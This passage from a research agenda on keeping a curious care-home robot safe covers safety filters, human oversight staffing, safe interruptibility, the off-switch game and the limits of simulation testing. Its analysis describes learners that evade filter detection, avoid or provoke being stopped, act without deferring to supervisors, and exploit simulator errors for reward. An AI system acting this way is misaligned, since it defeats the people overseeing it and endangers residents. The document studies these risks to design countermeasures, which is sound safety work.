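This research agenda reports no experiments of its own, but the evidence it cites suggests that the difficulty is in understanding the scene. In 30 trials of one context-aware filter on a four-legged robot, the remaining failures came from misreading the situation or misplacing the boundary, never from failing to enforce a correct boundary. A filter that must recognise cords, owners and thickened tea also needs large learned models, so it loses the simplicity that made a separate filter attractive. A reasonable compromise is to let such a filter add restrictions but never relax the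 distance and contact limits beneath it.

### Whether the learner comes to lean on the filter

If the filter always blocks unsafe commands, the policy has little incentive to learn to avoid them. Suppose the care-home robot's policy commands the arm to move at full speed towards a resident, and the filter stops it in time. The reward depends on the outcome, a safe stop close to an interesting person, so the command isn't penalised. The policy may even learn to rely on the filter to stop the arm.

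*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a safety layer that stays active during both training and use. A real robot trained this way held out a cup of water, kept it upright and avoided a person who was reaching for an orange while looking at a phone. The policy meets the same conditions in use as in training, but it has never had to be safe without the layer, so its behaviour if a sensor fails is largely unknown.

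An intrinsic reward can make a robot depend more on its safety filter. In *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction*, Pandya and Liu (2022) simulated a robot learning how a person reacts to it, with a safety controller that kept the two apart. The robot triggered the controller 19.7 times in 100 steps when it sought out uncertainty, 6.3 times when it simply headed for its goal, and 0.9 times when it avoided uncertainty. The uncertainty-seeking robot stayed close to the person because it had most to learn there. If the controller missed the same small fraction of dangerous moments in each case, the uncertainty-seeking robot would cause about 22 times as many failures as the uncertainty-avoiding one.

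The simulated person followed a simple formula, so the ratio will not hold in a day room, though the effect will probably be in the same direction. The uncertainty-seeking robot also learned the best model of the person. The safety controller made that model worse when the person reacted only at close range, but had almost no effect on it when the person reacted from further away, because the robot could then learn from a safe distance.

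Penalizing the robot whenever the filter intervenes should discourage reckless commands, but it also rewards the robot for avoiding detection. A policy that learns to approach residents from behind a high-backed chair, where the filter's sensors cannot detect them, would trigger fewer interventions and be more dangerous. It seems safer to apply the penalty only in simulation, where designers know the true distance to every simulated person and can penalize closeness whether or not the filter detects it. In the day room, the filter can count its interventions where the learner cannot access the total and report it to staff, who would want to know if it doubled in a week.

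## Arranging human oversight that can act in time

People can notice things that the safety filter misses, such as a walking frame left out of its owner's reach, but they react slowly and get bored. The law may require "human oversight", which can mean any of four jobs. A safety case that relies on oversight has to state who will do which job and whether they will have enough time to do it.

| Job | What the person must see | Time available | What tends to go wrong |
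|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a goal before the robot pursues it | The goal, and the people and objects it involves | As long as the robot can wait | Approval becomes a habit |
| Watch the robot and stop it | The robot, what it is holding, and everyone nearby | Often less than a second | Slow reactions; lapses of attention |
| Take over by remote control | Camera views, the arm's position, and what the robot was attempting | Seconds to minutes, once the robot has stopped safely | The person misjudges the situation or botches the recovery |
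| Review the logs afterwards | Recordings, stops, contacts and complaints | Hours to days | Too much data; nobody looks at what no alarm flagged |

### Watching the robot and stopping it

Suppose a supervisor in the day room holds a stop button, and 1.5 s pass between the first sign of danger and the start of braking, including the robot's own delay of 0.1 s. At 1.0 m/s, the arm travels 1.5 m before braking starts and 0.15 m during braking, a total of 1.65 m, compared with 0.25 m for an automatic stop. The arm can reach 0.7 m to either side of its base, so it could sweep across its whole reach before the supervisor's stop took effect. Using 1.5 s instead of 0.1 s in the separation formula raises the required distance from 1.09 m to 4.73 m, and few day rooms have enough space for everyone to stay that far away.

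With five robots, the supervisor also has to be looking at the right one. If she checks each in turn for 4 s, every robot goes unwatched for 16 s at a time. If a danger arises at a random moment, there is a 20% chance that she is already watching that robot. Otherwise, the danger continues for 8 s on average, and up to 16 s, before she looks back at it, and her reaction time starts only then.

Even a supervisor who sees a problem may wait before acting. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to watch a simulated robot explore four tunnels and to redirect it when it needed help. Novices stepped in earliest, while more experienced people gave the robot time to recover. One participant reported waiting 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved the problem by itself. Waiting is sensible in an empty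 tunnel but would be dangerous if the robot were tugging at a blanket on someone's lap.

The novices were also overconfident. They rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experts, but the robot explored no more ground after their help than it had alone. In one tunnel, the robot's main mistake was choosing a long passage it had already explored over a short new one, and only a few participants noticed. The study had only five experts, so its comparisons between groups are rough. Still, it shows that people who are paying attention can easily miss a mistake that looks like normal behavior.

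*A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* reports that the attention of people monitoring computer networks for attacks typically starts to decline within 15 minutes, and sometimes within 8. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* cites a similar decline among trained lifeguards within 10 minutes, regardless of experience. Lifeguards are a good comparison for people supervising robots because both watch for a rare event that leaves little time to act.

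A more reliable robot can make this worse. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes how supervisors of systems that rarely fail become complacent and struggle to understand failures when they occur. If the care-home filter works well, a supervisor may go months without needing the button. An exploring robot also has no routine, so she cannot spot trouble by looking for departures from one.

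Zhou and Hong (2026), in *Attune*, recorded the gaze of people supervising several robots and found that gaze patterns varied from person to person. The regular cycle of 4 s per robot is therefore optimistic, and designers would need to check it with the staff who will do the job.

A stop button is still useful for harms that develop slowly. If the robot has parked in front of the toilet door or is frightening someone, a delay of 1.5 s hardly matters, and the filter may not detect a problem.

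### Approving goals

Approval is a better job for a person because the robot can wait for an answer. But the robot must be able to present its goal in a form people understand. A robot with a competence reward may have such a goal, for example "spoon in the tray". A robot with a novelty reward may have only a policy that chooses its next movement, and a discovered skill may be identified only by a number. Designers would have to add a component that describes what the robot is about to do and show that its descriptions are accurate.

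If each of the five robots proposes a new goal every two minutes, the supervisor gets an approval request every 24 s, or 150 an hour. At 10 s per request, she spends 42% of her time on approvals and isn't watching any robot during that time.

The best-documented early case of robots proposing their own tasks around people comes from Google DeepMind. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes 77,000 trials with 53 robots over seven months in four occupied office buildings. More than 20 robots ran at once at peak times. Each had a wheeled base, one arm and a camera, much like the care-home robot.

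A robot drove to a place with objects nearby, and an AI model described the camera image. A language model then proposed tasks, and a check compared them with written rules. The check either rejected each task or assigned it to a scripted picking routine, a learned policy or a person with a remote control. The robot attempted one of the accepted tasks, chosen at random. The goals came from a language model rather than an intrinsic reward, but as with intrinsically motivated robots, the supervisors did not know what the robots would try next.

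Ahn and colleagues adapted the first three rules from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. A robot may not injure a human being, must protect itself unless this conflicts with the first rule, and must obey people unless this conflicts with either of the first two. They ranked self-protection above obedience because people might request tasks that would damage the robots, but in a care home, an order to stop should rank above self-protection. Other rules excluded tasks that involved living things, sharp objects, electrical equipment or anything heavier than a book, and tasks that needed two arms.

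In addition to the rules, the researchers had each person supervise three to five mobile robots, or up to eight stationary ones. Unless a barrier surrounded the workspace, someone had to keep all the robots in sight. A robot paused if the force on its joints passed a threshold, and every robot had a physical stop button. Staff also removed unsafe objects beforehand.

In a sample of 259 proposed tasks, the researchers judged 31 to be unsafe or impossible for the robot. The automatic check rejected 17 of these, along with 28 acceptable tasks. The other 14 all went to people operating the robot by remote control, who refused them. This is good evidence for human approval, but these people were about to perform the tasks themselves, which gave them more reason to think carefully than people who only approve tasks would have. Trials run by remote control were only about 4% of the total.

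The automatic check left 214 tasks, of which 14 (6.5%) were unsuitable. At that rate, the care-home supervisor would have to catch about ten bad goals an hour among 140 good ones. Newer language models would probably propose fewer bad goals, but a supervisor may be less likely to notice a bad goal if only one appears a day.

When the researchers prompted the language model to propose unsafe tasks, a check that included the written rules caught 34 of 36, while a check without them caught 4.

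AutoRT also shows how a novelty score can influence the supervisor. The system scored each trial by how different it looked from earlier ones. In a small pilot, the robot announced the score aloud and the supervisor rearranged the room to raise it, which led to overturned recycling bins and objects on chairs. This helped the system collect varied data, but a care home should keep such scores from the person holding the stop button.

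### From AutoRT to larger fleets

Some later work has improved the rules. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduces ASIMOV, a benchmark for common-sense safety judgements. Automatic amendments to one generated set of rules raised its alignment score from 68.7% to 80.6%, but almost one judgement in five was still wrong. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) combines common-sense safety reasoning with lower-level protection such as collision avoidance, and introduces a harder version of the benchmark.

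Researchers have also continued to build systems that choose tasks. *RoboGene* (2026) generates varied tasks automatically, using human-verified feedback. Its researchers collected 18,000 recordings of robots at work. *CAFE* (2026) describes a robot that decides what needs doing from its surroundings, without scene-specific instructions, and uses each outcome to choose its next task.

The largest fleets, however, have practised tasks that people assigned. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025), one operator monitored three or four tabletop robots during runs of about 20 hours. The robots judged their own success, and the operator mainly reset the tables. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people oversaw twelve robots. One walked among them, reset objects and called for takeovers, while the other stayed at a remote-control station.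 In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots learned together while operators labelled each attempt a success or failure and reset the scene.

These ratios are a poor guide to staffing a care home. When a tabletop robot fails at an assigned task, it usually just drops something, and it can wait for a reset without blocking anyone. AutoRT, in which one person supervised three to five robots, is the closest comparison, but its bystanders were office workers, not frail residents.

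### Taking over by remote control

The division of labour in Zhai and colleagues' system would suit a care home. A carer in the room knows the residents and can call for help, and a remote operator knows how to free a jammed arm. The robot should first stop safely on its own, because the operator needs time to work out what has happened.

A common estimate of how many robots one person can handle is the fan-out,

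number of robots = time between interactions / time per interaction.

*FleetScape* (2026) applies this to drones. Each drone needed attention about every 263 s, and the formula gave about ten drones per pilot, which implies roughly 26 s per interaction.

Averages like this don't show how often two robots need help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates, from measurements of single robots, that ten learning robots would occupy an operator for 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. In the busiest case, if the robots needed help independently of one another, two or more would need it at once for about two minutes in every hour. One would have to wait, and in a day room it might be standing in a doorway or holding a cup of hot tea. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote operators for automated vehicles, similarly concludes that the number of vehicles one operator can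 handle depends on how long a vehicle can go without attention, though its data came from alert, rested operators.

If the robot called for help, people would not have to watch it constantly, and most participants in the tunnel study preferred this. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a robot to ask when it was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to help. In simulation and with a physical robot, this reduced unnecessary alerts and helped novices without making experts perform worse. They compared the method with a simple rule that raised an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 cm in 12 s.

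Both methods detect a lack of progress rather than danger. A curious robot that is pulling at a resident's sleeve and learning quickly from her reactions is making progress by its own measure, so neither method would make it call for help. Requests for help therefore need separate triggers, such as a person within reach or an object the robot cannot identify.

The takeover itself can also fail. *Body and Soul* (2026) tested an AI model as the supervisor of a robot policy. The policy failed 48 scenes both with and without supervision, and the supervisor had intervened in 46 of them. The failures came afterwards, during the corrective grasp, the retry or the return of control. A human operator may be better at this, but will still have to start from the same awkward grasp or half-open drawer. Tests of remote control should therefore start with the robot already in a realistic failure.

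### Reviewing the logs

Reviewers have plenty of time, but there are too many recordings for them to watch. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, each robot produced a recording about every four minutes, and one recording of a phone-packing task was 1.58 GB. At that rate and size, five care-home robots would produce 75 recordings, or about 120 GB, an hour. Zhai and colleagues write that manual inspection does not scale to fleets, and they use a model to divide recordings into periods of progress, idleness, failure and recovery. These labels help with training but, like the requests for help, they are based on progress on a task, so the model may label a period as progress even if a resident was frightened during it.

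Reviewers can start with every stop, unexpected contact and complaint, then add a random sample of recordings to find problems that triggered no alarm. If one recording in 200 shows a particular dangerous habit, reviewers who check 20 random recordings a day have about a 10% chance of seeing it on any one day and a 95% chance within 30 days. That is fast enough to catch a habit that develops slowly, but too slow for one that could injure someone the first time it occurs.

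If a robot keeps learning, a reviewer's mistakes can also affect its later behaviour. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that robots which retrain on their own experience depend on a reliable check of success and failure. If reviewers mark a delivery as successful because the cup arrived, and miss that the robot brushed someone's face on the way, retraining can reinforce the whole movement.

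Staff may also trust the robot's account too much. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) examined what people do when a family healthcare robot contradicts someone's memory. Participants were more likely to follow the robot, and most often explained the disagreement by assuming the person had forgotten or overlooked something. This happened whether the robot explained itself a little or a lot, so more transparency may not solve the problem. If a care home resident with dementia reports that the robot moved her walking frame and its log does not show this, staff should check the video before deciding she is mistaken.

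### Dividing the work between people and automation

Anything that has to happen within a second or two must be automated, including every stop that prevents a collision. People are better at deciding which kinds of goals are acceptable, dealing with a robot that has already stopped, and looking for patterns in the logs. The supervisor's stop button should supplement the automatic stop, and the safety case shouldn't rely on it to prevent a fast impact.

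Approving goals in groups also works better than approving them one at a time. Staff could approve "handle empty cups on unoccupied tables" once, after careful thought, and have a separate component check that each new goal fits. If nine goals in ten fell into approved groups, the supervisor would face a decision every four minutes instead of every 24 s, which would give her time to look at the room before answering. *A human-centered safe robot reinforcement learning framework with interactive behaviors* (2023) describes the human labour needed to oversee exploration in complex settings as prohibitive, and suggests that robots should ask questions and explain themselves so that people can intervene less often.

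### Whether a learner comes to avoid being stopped

All this depends on the robot letting people stop it. A robot that keeps learning after deployment might learn that it collects more reward when the person who can stop it is absent. A robot with a frozen policy learns nothing new from being stopped, although it may have already learned unwanted behaviour in training.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in 2016. They aimed to design agents that "neither seek nor avoid interruptions", as *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) summarises it, and called this property safe interruptibility. In their model, an interruption temporarily replaces the robot's chosen action with another, such as standing still. The learner is safely interruptible if it still eventually learns the policy that would be best if nobody interrupted it again.

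Whether this works depends on how the robot learns. Suppose it approaches a drawer, and opening the drawer at the next step earns a reward of 10. Staff stop it half the time, which earns nothing, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Two standard algorithms value the approach differently:

- Q-learning uses the best action available at the next step: 0.9 × 10 = 9.
- Sarsa uses the action that actually follows: 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = 4.5 on average.

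If approaching a different drawer that staff can't see is worth 6, the Sarsa robot learns to go there. The Q-learning robot still prefers the first drawer, because the interruptions haven't changed its estimate. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, have the same weakness as Sarsa, though a simple modification sometimes fixes it. Ghasemipour and colleagues used one of these methods, and their operator could end an attempt by hand. A tabletop robot has little opportunity to avoid its operator, but a mobile one has more.

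*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that the guarantee for Q-learning holds only if people don't interrupt the learner all the time and the learner explores enough. The second condition is a problem because Cohen and colleagues' theorem shows that unlimited exploration can be dangerous. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) adds that a learner loses reward if a stop ends the trial early. It proposes feeding the interrupted robot false sensor readings so that it seems to the robot that it is still working and earning reward. For a curious robot, these readings would have to be as interesting as those from the real world.

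A curiosity reward causes a further problem because it changes with experience. If staff stop the robot before it opens a drawer, the contents stay novel and the drawer will be just as attractive the next day. The stop may itself be novel, which gives the robot a reason to provoke another. A robot rewarded for learning progress might keep testing what makes staff press the stop button. The usual analysis of Q-learning assumes a fixed reward, so it doesn't cover these cases.

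The off-switch game concerns a robot that reasons about the person's decision. In Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. The action has a value U for the person, and the robot is unsure what U is. Its incentive to let the person decide is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

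where E is the expected value and π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U.

Suppose the care-home robot wants to move a walking frame. It estimates an 80% chance that this is worth +1 to the owner and a 20% chance that it is worth −3. Acting at once is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average. If the supervisor always decides correctly, she blocks the bad cases, so asking is worth 0.8 and Δ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If she decides by tossing a coin, asking is worth only 0.1, and the robot does better by acting without her. A robot that is certain the move is worth +1 also does better by acting without her if she ever makes mistakes.

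A robot therefore defers only if it is unsure what people want and the person overseeing it usually judges well. A tired supervisor may not judge well. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of belief and human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the person's decision as a message to the robot, and repeats the warning about robots that are too certain of what an irrational person wants.

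An intrinsic reward removes the robot's reason to defer. In the game, the robot is trying to do what is good for the person, so it can learn about its own objective from her refusal. A curious robot is rewarded for information instead, and a refusal is no evidence of how many bits it would gain by opening the drawer. If opening the drawer earns 10 bits and the supervisor agrees 70% of the time, the robot can expect 7 bits from asking and 10 from going ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that treats a person as an ordinary part of its environment never does better by waiting for her decision.

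A robot that values its own empowerment has a more direct incentive to avoid being stopped, because it has no options once it is switched off. If it also values the supervisor's empowerment, that may counteract this incentive, since a working stop button is one of her options. The outcome then depends on how the robot weights the two, as in the alcove example.

These predictions come from simple models, and a robot is unlikely to learn to avoid people if it cannot predict when they will stop it. Designers can test for avoidance by training simulated copies of the robot with frequent, rare or no interruptions, then comparing how the copies behave when the person with the stop button is present and when that person is absent. If the interrupted copies keep out of the person's sight, the learning method needs to change. Even if they do not, the real robot may learn to avoid people from cues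 that the simulator lacks, such as the sound of a carer's footsteps. The stop button should therefore cut power to the motors through a circuit that the learning system cannot influence, and staff should check whether the robot behaves differently when a supervisor is in the room.

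## Judging what evidence from simulation alone can show

Most research on skill discovery has stayed in simulation, as Cathomen and colleagues point out. Anyone assessing the care-home robot is therefore likely to receive results from many simulated trials and few real ones.

Simulation results support some claims better than others. A developer might use them to argue that a design can fail, that one design is better than another, that a safety filter's logic is correct, or that the robot will rarely harm real people. A simulator only has to be roughly right about an arm, a hand and a table to show that a robot arm can trap a hand against a table. Showing that this will happen less than once in ten years also requires the simulator to be right about how often people rest their hands there and whether they pull them away.

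### Physics, sensing and people

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reviews how simulators differ from the real world. Most simulators treat objects as perfectly rigid and use simple rules for contact and friction. A paper cup in such a simulator keeps its shape under a grip that would crush a real cup and spill tea on a person sitting below. Simulators also check for contact only at intervals. If they check every 10 ms, an arm moving at 1.0 m/s travels 1 cm between checks, so it can pass through the edge of a blanket without the simulator registering contact.

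Real sensors tend to fail in patterns. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of depth readings that drop out on shiny or transparent surfaces, whereas many simulators add random noise of a fixed size. Suppose the care-home robot's sensor misses a resident in 5% of readings, and the filter fails only if this happens three times in a row. If the misses are independent, as they would be in a simple simulator, the chance of three in a row is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If they come from a shiny blanket over her knees, one miss makes the next almost certain, and the chance is close to 1 in 20, about 400 times higher with the same average error rate.

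People are even harder to model. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulated people usually follow preset movement patterns and have a few basic reactions to the robot. A simulated resident might stop whenever the robot comes within a metre, while a real one might grab its arm to steady herself. Running the simulator longer will not produce a reaction that nobody programmed. *HRIBench* (2026), which presents a simulated benchmark for robots that work with people, warns against treating the benchmark as a real-world safety evaluation.

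### A different world teaches different skills

The gap between simulation and reality poses a further problem for intrinsically motivated robots, because what they learn depends on what there is to be curious about. An ordinary robot trained in a poor copy of a day room may do its assigned task badly in the real one, whereas a curious robot may learn entirely different behaviours from those it would learn in the real room.

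A simulated handbag, for example, may be a single closed shape with nothing inside. Once the robot has seen it from a few sides, it earns little more novelty reward from the bag. A real bag opens and contains keys, letters and tablets, so the robot has a reason to keep exploring it. Even if the robot went a million simulated hours without opening a bag, that would be no evidence of what it would do with bags in the day room. Similarly, if a simulated resident has ten preset reactions, the robot stops earning reward for learning progress from her once it has learned all ten. A real resident's reactions keep changing, so that reward may never run out.

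The experiment in which Cathomen and colleagues' simulated robot rammed a 10 kg box shows the effect on a small scale. The ramming depended on there being a box to ram, and tests on open ground would have given no hint of it. (They had also added a reward for moving the box, so the change of world was not the only cause.)

*Physical AI* describes the general problem as a distribution gap, in which training does not cover the objects and tasks that the robot later encounters. Training in more varied simulated worlds should help, including with curious robots, but each addition may change the skills a curious robot acquires, so testers would have to repeat their earlier tests.

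A robot with a frozen policy keeps the skills it learned in the simulator, although it may apply them to things it has never met. A robot that continues learning starts picking up new skills from the real room as soon as it arrives. Designers can get some idea of how much a room's contents affect what the robot learns by training copies of it in simulated rooms with different contents. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed training copies that differed only in their random seeds, which would not reveal this effect. If adding bags that open to the simulator leads to new hazards, other things missing from it may also create hazards.

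### Learners that exploit the simulator

Learning algorithms are good at finding errors in simulators. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can score very well by exploiting inaccuracies and corner cases in the software, and that moving such a policy to a real robot can endanger people nearby. For example, if simulated residents always step out of the way, a robot rewarded for crossing the room quickly may learn to drive straight at them, because this has never caused a collision in simulation.

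Curiosity probably makes the problem worse, because the robot can earn reward from the simulator's errors. Simplified contact models sometimes produce forces with no physical cause. For example, if the gripper presses a cup into a table until the two shapes overlap, the software may separate them by flinging the cup across the room. A robot rewarded for surprise may therefore learn to press cups hard into tables in simulation and keep doing it in the day room.

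Simulators built from video-generating models have stranger errors. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests at Google DeepMind in which a video model generated what the robot's cameras would see after each movement. In one example, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. A novelty reward would encourage a robot to repeat whatever it had done just before such an error.

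Testers can look for skills that depend on simulator errors by replaying each learned skill in a second simulator with a different physics engine. A skill that fails there may depend on such an error. Passing doesn't rule this out, because both simulators may share an error, such as treating every cup as rigid.

### Why failures count for more than passes

Suppose an assessor thinks that the care-home robot's design is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and then sees the result of a simulated test. Safe designs pass this test 95% of the time. Unsafe designs pass it 60% of the time, because many of their dangers involve things the simulator leaves out. Bayes' rule, which weighs each possibility by how strongly it predicted the result, gives the assessor's new belief that the design is safe:

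after a pass: (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 0.61

after a failure: (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.40) ≈ 0.11

Passing the test raises belief that the design is safe from 50% to 61%, while failing lowers it to 11%. Repeating the test may add nothing, because if an unsafe design passes when the simulator has no wet floors, it will pass every time. Adding the missing hazards to the simulator is more useful. If only 10% of unsafe designs then pass, a pass raises belief to about 90%. But nobody can know that the figure is 10% without real-world evidence about which designs are unsafe.

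A failure in simulation is strong evidence that a design is unsafe only if safe designs rarely fail there. *VLPSA* (2026), which presents a safety filter for robot arms, describes one way a safe design can fail. The simulator's contact shapes can extend beyond the visible objects, and touching an invisible edge can throw the arm off course and into the object itself. If problems like this made safe designs fail 30% of the time, a failure would lower the estimated probability that a design is safe only to about 43%.

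Testers should try to reproduce important failures from simulation on a real robot, without using a real person. Choromanski and colleagues did this with failures they had found in their video simulator. The simulated robot touched a human hand beside a red block when told to grab the block quickly, and it closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still inside when told to close it. The real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways when the researchers recreated the scenes with props.

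*RedVLA* (2026) reports a similar check with two real robot arms, which succeeded more than 90% of the time at simple tasks such as putting a carrot on a bowl. When the researchers added a knife to the target object and stood cups in the arm's path, the arms picked up the knife or knocked over cups in more than 80% of trials (ten per task). The results from both groups show that a simulator can find dangerous behaviour that ordinary tests of success would miss. However, both groups repeated only a few selected scenes, so we cannot tell from their results what share of all simulated failures are real.

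### Comparing designs

Researchers usually judge a simulator by running the same policies in it and on a real robot, then calculating the correlation, *r*, between the two sets of scores. An *r* of 1 means the scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Even an *r* of 1 does not show that the simulated and real scores are equal. If three policies lead to an injury in 1, 2 and 3 out of 10,000 simulated trials, but in 10, 20 and 30 out of 10,000 real ones, *r* is 1 even though the simulator understates the danger tenfold.

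Recent studies have compared simulated and real results in several ways. *RoboWorld* (2026) used a world model to repeat the tests from a public leaderboard of real robots. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three conventional simulators on nine tabletop tasks, with changes to the images, layout, instructions and objects. In *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026), the person who ran the real trials did not know the simulated results, which guards against biased scoring. *DREAM* (2026) reconstructed real scenes in simulation and ran the same policies in both.

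These studies all measured how well the robots did their tasks, as did Choromanski and colleagues in their main comparison. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also measured how often the robot broke a safety rule, for instance by knocking something over while opening a drawer.

| Work | Real-world comparison | What the simulator had to predict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboWorld* | Leaderboard scores of 8 policies | Task performance | r = 0.989 |
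| *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* | 1,115 trials, 5 policies | Task success | Average r of 0.40, 0.73 and 0.79 for the three simulators |
| *Contact-Anchored Policies* | 250 trials, 4 versions of a policy | Success at picking up objects | Strong agreement |
| *DREAM* | 2 tasks, 3 types of policy | Task success | Comparison between policies preserved; simulated rates mostly 7 to 14 points too low |
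| Choromanski and colleagues | Over 1,600 trials, 8 versions of a policy | Task success | Order predicted well; simulated rates too low |
| Peng and colleagues | 360 trials, 3 policies | Task success | r = 0.91 |
| Peng and colleagues | The same 360 trials | Safety violations | r = 0.09 |

A good simulator can evidently help a developer choose the policy that is better at a task. But a simulator that ranks policies correctly under one kind of change may not do so under another. In *A Practical Recipe*, one simulator's ranking of the five policies was identical to the ranking from real robots when the wording of the instructions changed, but the correlation between the two rankings was zero when the lighting and image quality changed.

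The results from Peng and colleagues are much less encouraging for safety. They conclude that simulation predicts which policy is safer but not how unsafe it is. The first claim needs some care, because the simulator ranked the policies correctly by "safe success", which requires the robot to finish the task without breaking a rule. A more capable robot can score higher without being more careful. On violations alone, the simulator's ranking of one policy above another was correct in only two of six cases.

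Some of that disagreement may come from the measurements. The real scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones, and a human operator judged the real violations while software judged the simulated ones. Each of the 12 comparisons also had only 30 trials in simulation and 30 in reality, so the figure of 0.09 is only a rough estimate. The result is still a reason not to treat a high correlation for task success as evidence about safety.

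Video-based simulators and other world models also miss the conditions in which a policy starts to fail. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared seven of them with a conventional simulator. In one task, turning a bottle a further 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate in the conventional simulator from 100% to zero. Two of the models predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points, four predicted a rise and one predicted no change. Across 420 such comparisons, the models understated the size of the change 95.2% of the time. These results don't include any further difference between the conventional simulator and the real world.

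An assessor cannot simply correct for a known bias, because simulation can either underestimate or overestimate success. The simulated success rates in the table tend to be too low, but *GigaWorld-1* (2026) reports that the world models it used for comparison often overestimated success, and it identifies failures involving contact as a particular problem. *MiraBench* (2026) includes a case in which the robot should fail to lift a milk carton, but the model generates a clean lift. The paper attributes this to training data in which most attempts succeed. Such data presumably contains even fewer videos of robots injuring people than of failed attempts.

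### Checking the filter

Simulation is better suited to testing the logic of a safety filter. Testers can send the simulated filter millions of commands and check that the arm always stops in time if the person's measured position is correct and the arm brakes as expected. They should use the same code that will run on the real robot, since even a mismatched control rate or a missing safety check can change how a robot behaves, as Aljalbout and colleagues point out.

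Simulation cannot show that these two conditions will hold in the day room. In the simulated tests of *VLPSA*, the filter received perfect, noiseless sensor data, but it still could not protect against obstacles the sensors never observed or an object that slipped in the gripper after pickup.

In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), researchers moved a policy and its filter from simulation to a real robot. The robot had no collisions in 18 trials with the filter on, but collided in 27.8% of trials with it off. Its task success was 61.1%, compared with 77.1% in simulation, mainly because its position tracking drifted and its movements were less exact. The drift did not affect the filter because it used only a laser sensor that detected obstacles. This is good evidence for giving the filter its own sensors, but 18 trials are few. A robot that collided in one trial out of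 ten would have a 15% chance of completing all 18 without a collision.

### Estimating how rare harm will be

Van Lier and colleagues warn that nobody knows how probable the simulated scenarios are. This matters because the rate of harm depends on how often a dangerous situation arises as well as how often it then leads to an injury. Suppose a full cup stands within the robot's reach in 1% of simulated afternoons, and the robot spills it on someone in one of every 100 such afternoons. The simulated rate is then one spill in 10,000 afternoons. But if staff actually leave a cup within reach in 20% of afternoons, the true rate is one in 500, even if the simulator's physics is perfect.

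A robot can also look safe because it does very little. Peng and colleagues found that policies not trained on their tasks broke no safety rule in 78% to 83% of simulated trials. In half to four-fifths of those apparently safe trials, the robot never engaged with any of the task's objects. After training, one policy engaged with objects in 84% of trials instead of 41%, and its violation rate in those trials fell from 54% to 21%. Its overall violation rate fell much less, from 22.3% to 17.5%, because it engaged more often. An overall rate would similarly overstate the safety of a curious robot that spent most of its simulated time standing in odd poses. Testers should therefore report harm per hour spent near people or handling objects, as well as per hour of running.

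*Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* is one of the few studies to directly compare danger in simulation and reality, using small robots in place of people. One robot had to travel along a corridor among five others, and the researchers measured how long another robot was within 0.22 m of it. They ran each controller 54 times with real robots and 88 times in simulation.

| Controller | Time in danger, simulated | Time in danger, real |
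|---|---|---|
| Simple obstacle avoidance | 22.3% | 25.2% |
| Simulating each possible move first | 0.35% | 2.05% |

The simulator correctly predicted which controller was safer, and its estimate for simple obstacle avoidance was nearly right. But it understated the danger of the safer controller by a factor of about six, even though a motion-capture system supplied almost exact positions and the other robots ran known programs.

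The same pattern may well appear elsewhere. As designers remove the dangers a simulator includes, the dangers it omits make up a larger share of those that remain. The simulator's estimate could then have the largest relative error for the safest designs, which are the ones someone might want to approve.

### How engineers validate a simulator

Other industries have also had to decide when to trust a simulation when lives are at stake. During the space shuttle Columbia's last flight in 2003, engineers assessed the damage from a piece of foam using a model whose test data covered only much smaller debris. After the accident, NASA developed a standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009. It distinguishes verification, which checks that the software solves its equations correctly, from validation, which compares the results with the real world. The original 2008 version rated a simulation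 from 0 to 4 on eight factors, including the quality of its input data and the uncertainty of its results. The highest rating for validation required agreement with real-world data.

The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles lets manufacturers include simulated tests in an application for approval if they show that the simulator is credible. They have to examine its capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. A simulator that is credible for motorway driving therefore might not be credible for a car park full of pedestrians. A care-home simulator would likewise need separate evidence that it credibly represents the robot arm's braking, the sensors and the residents.

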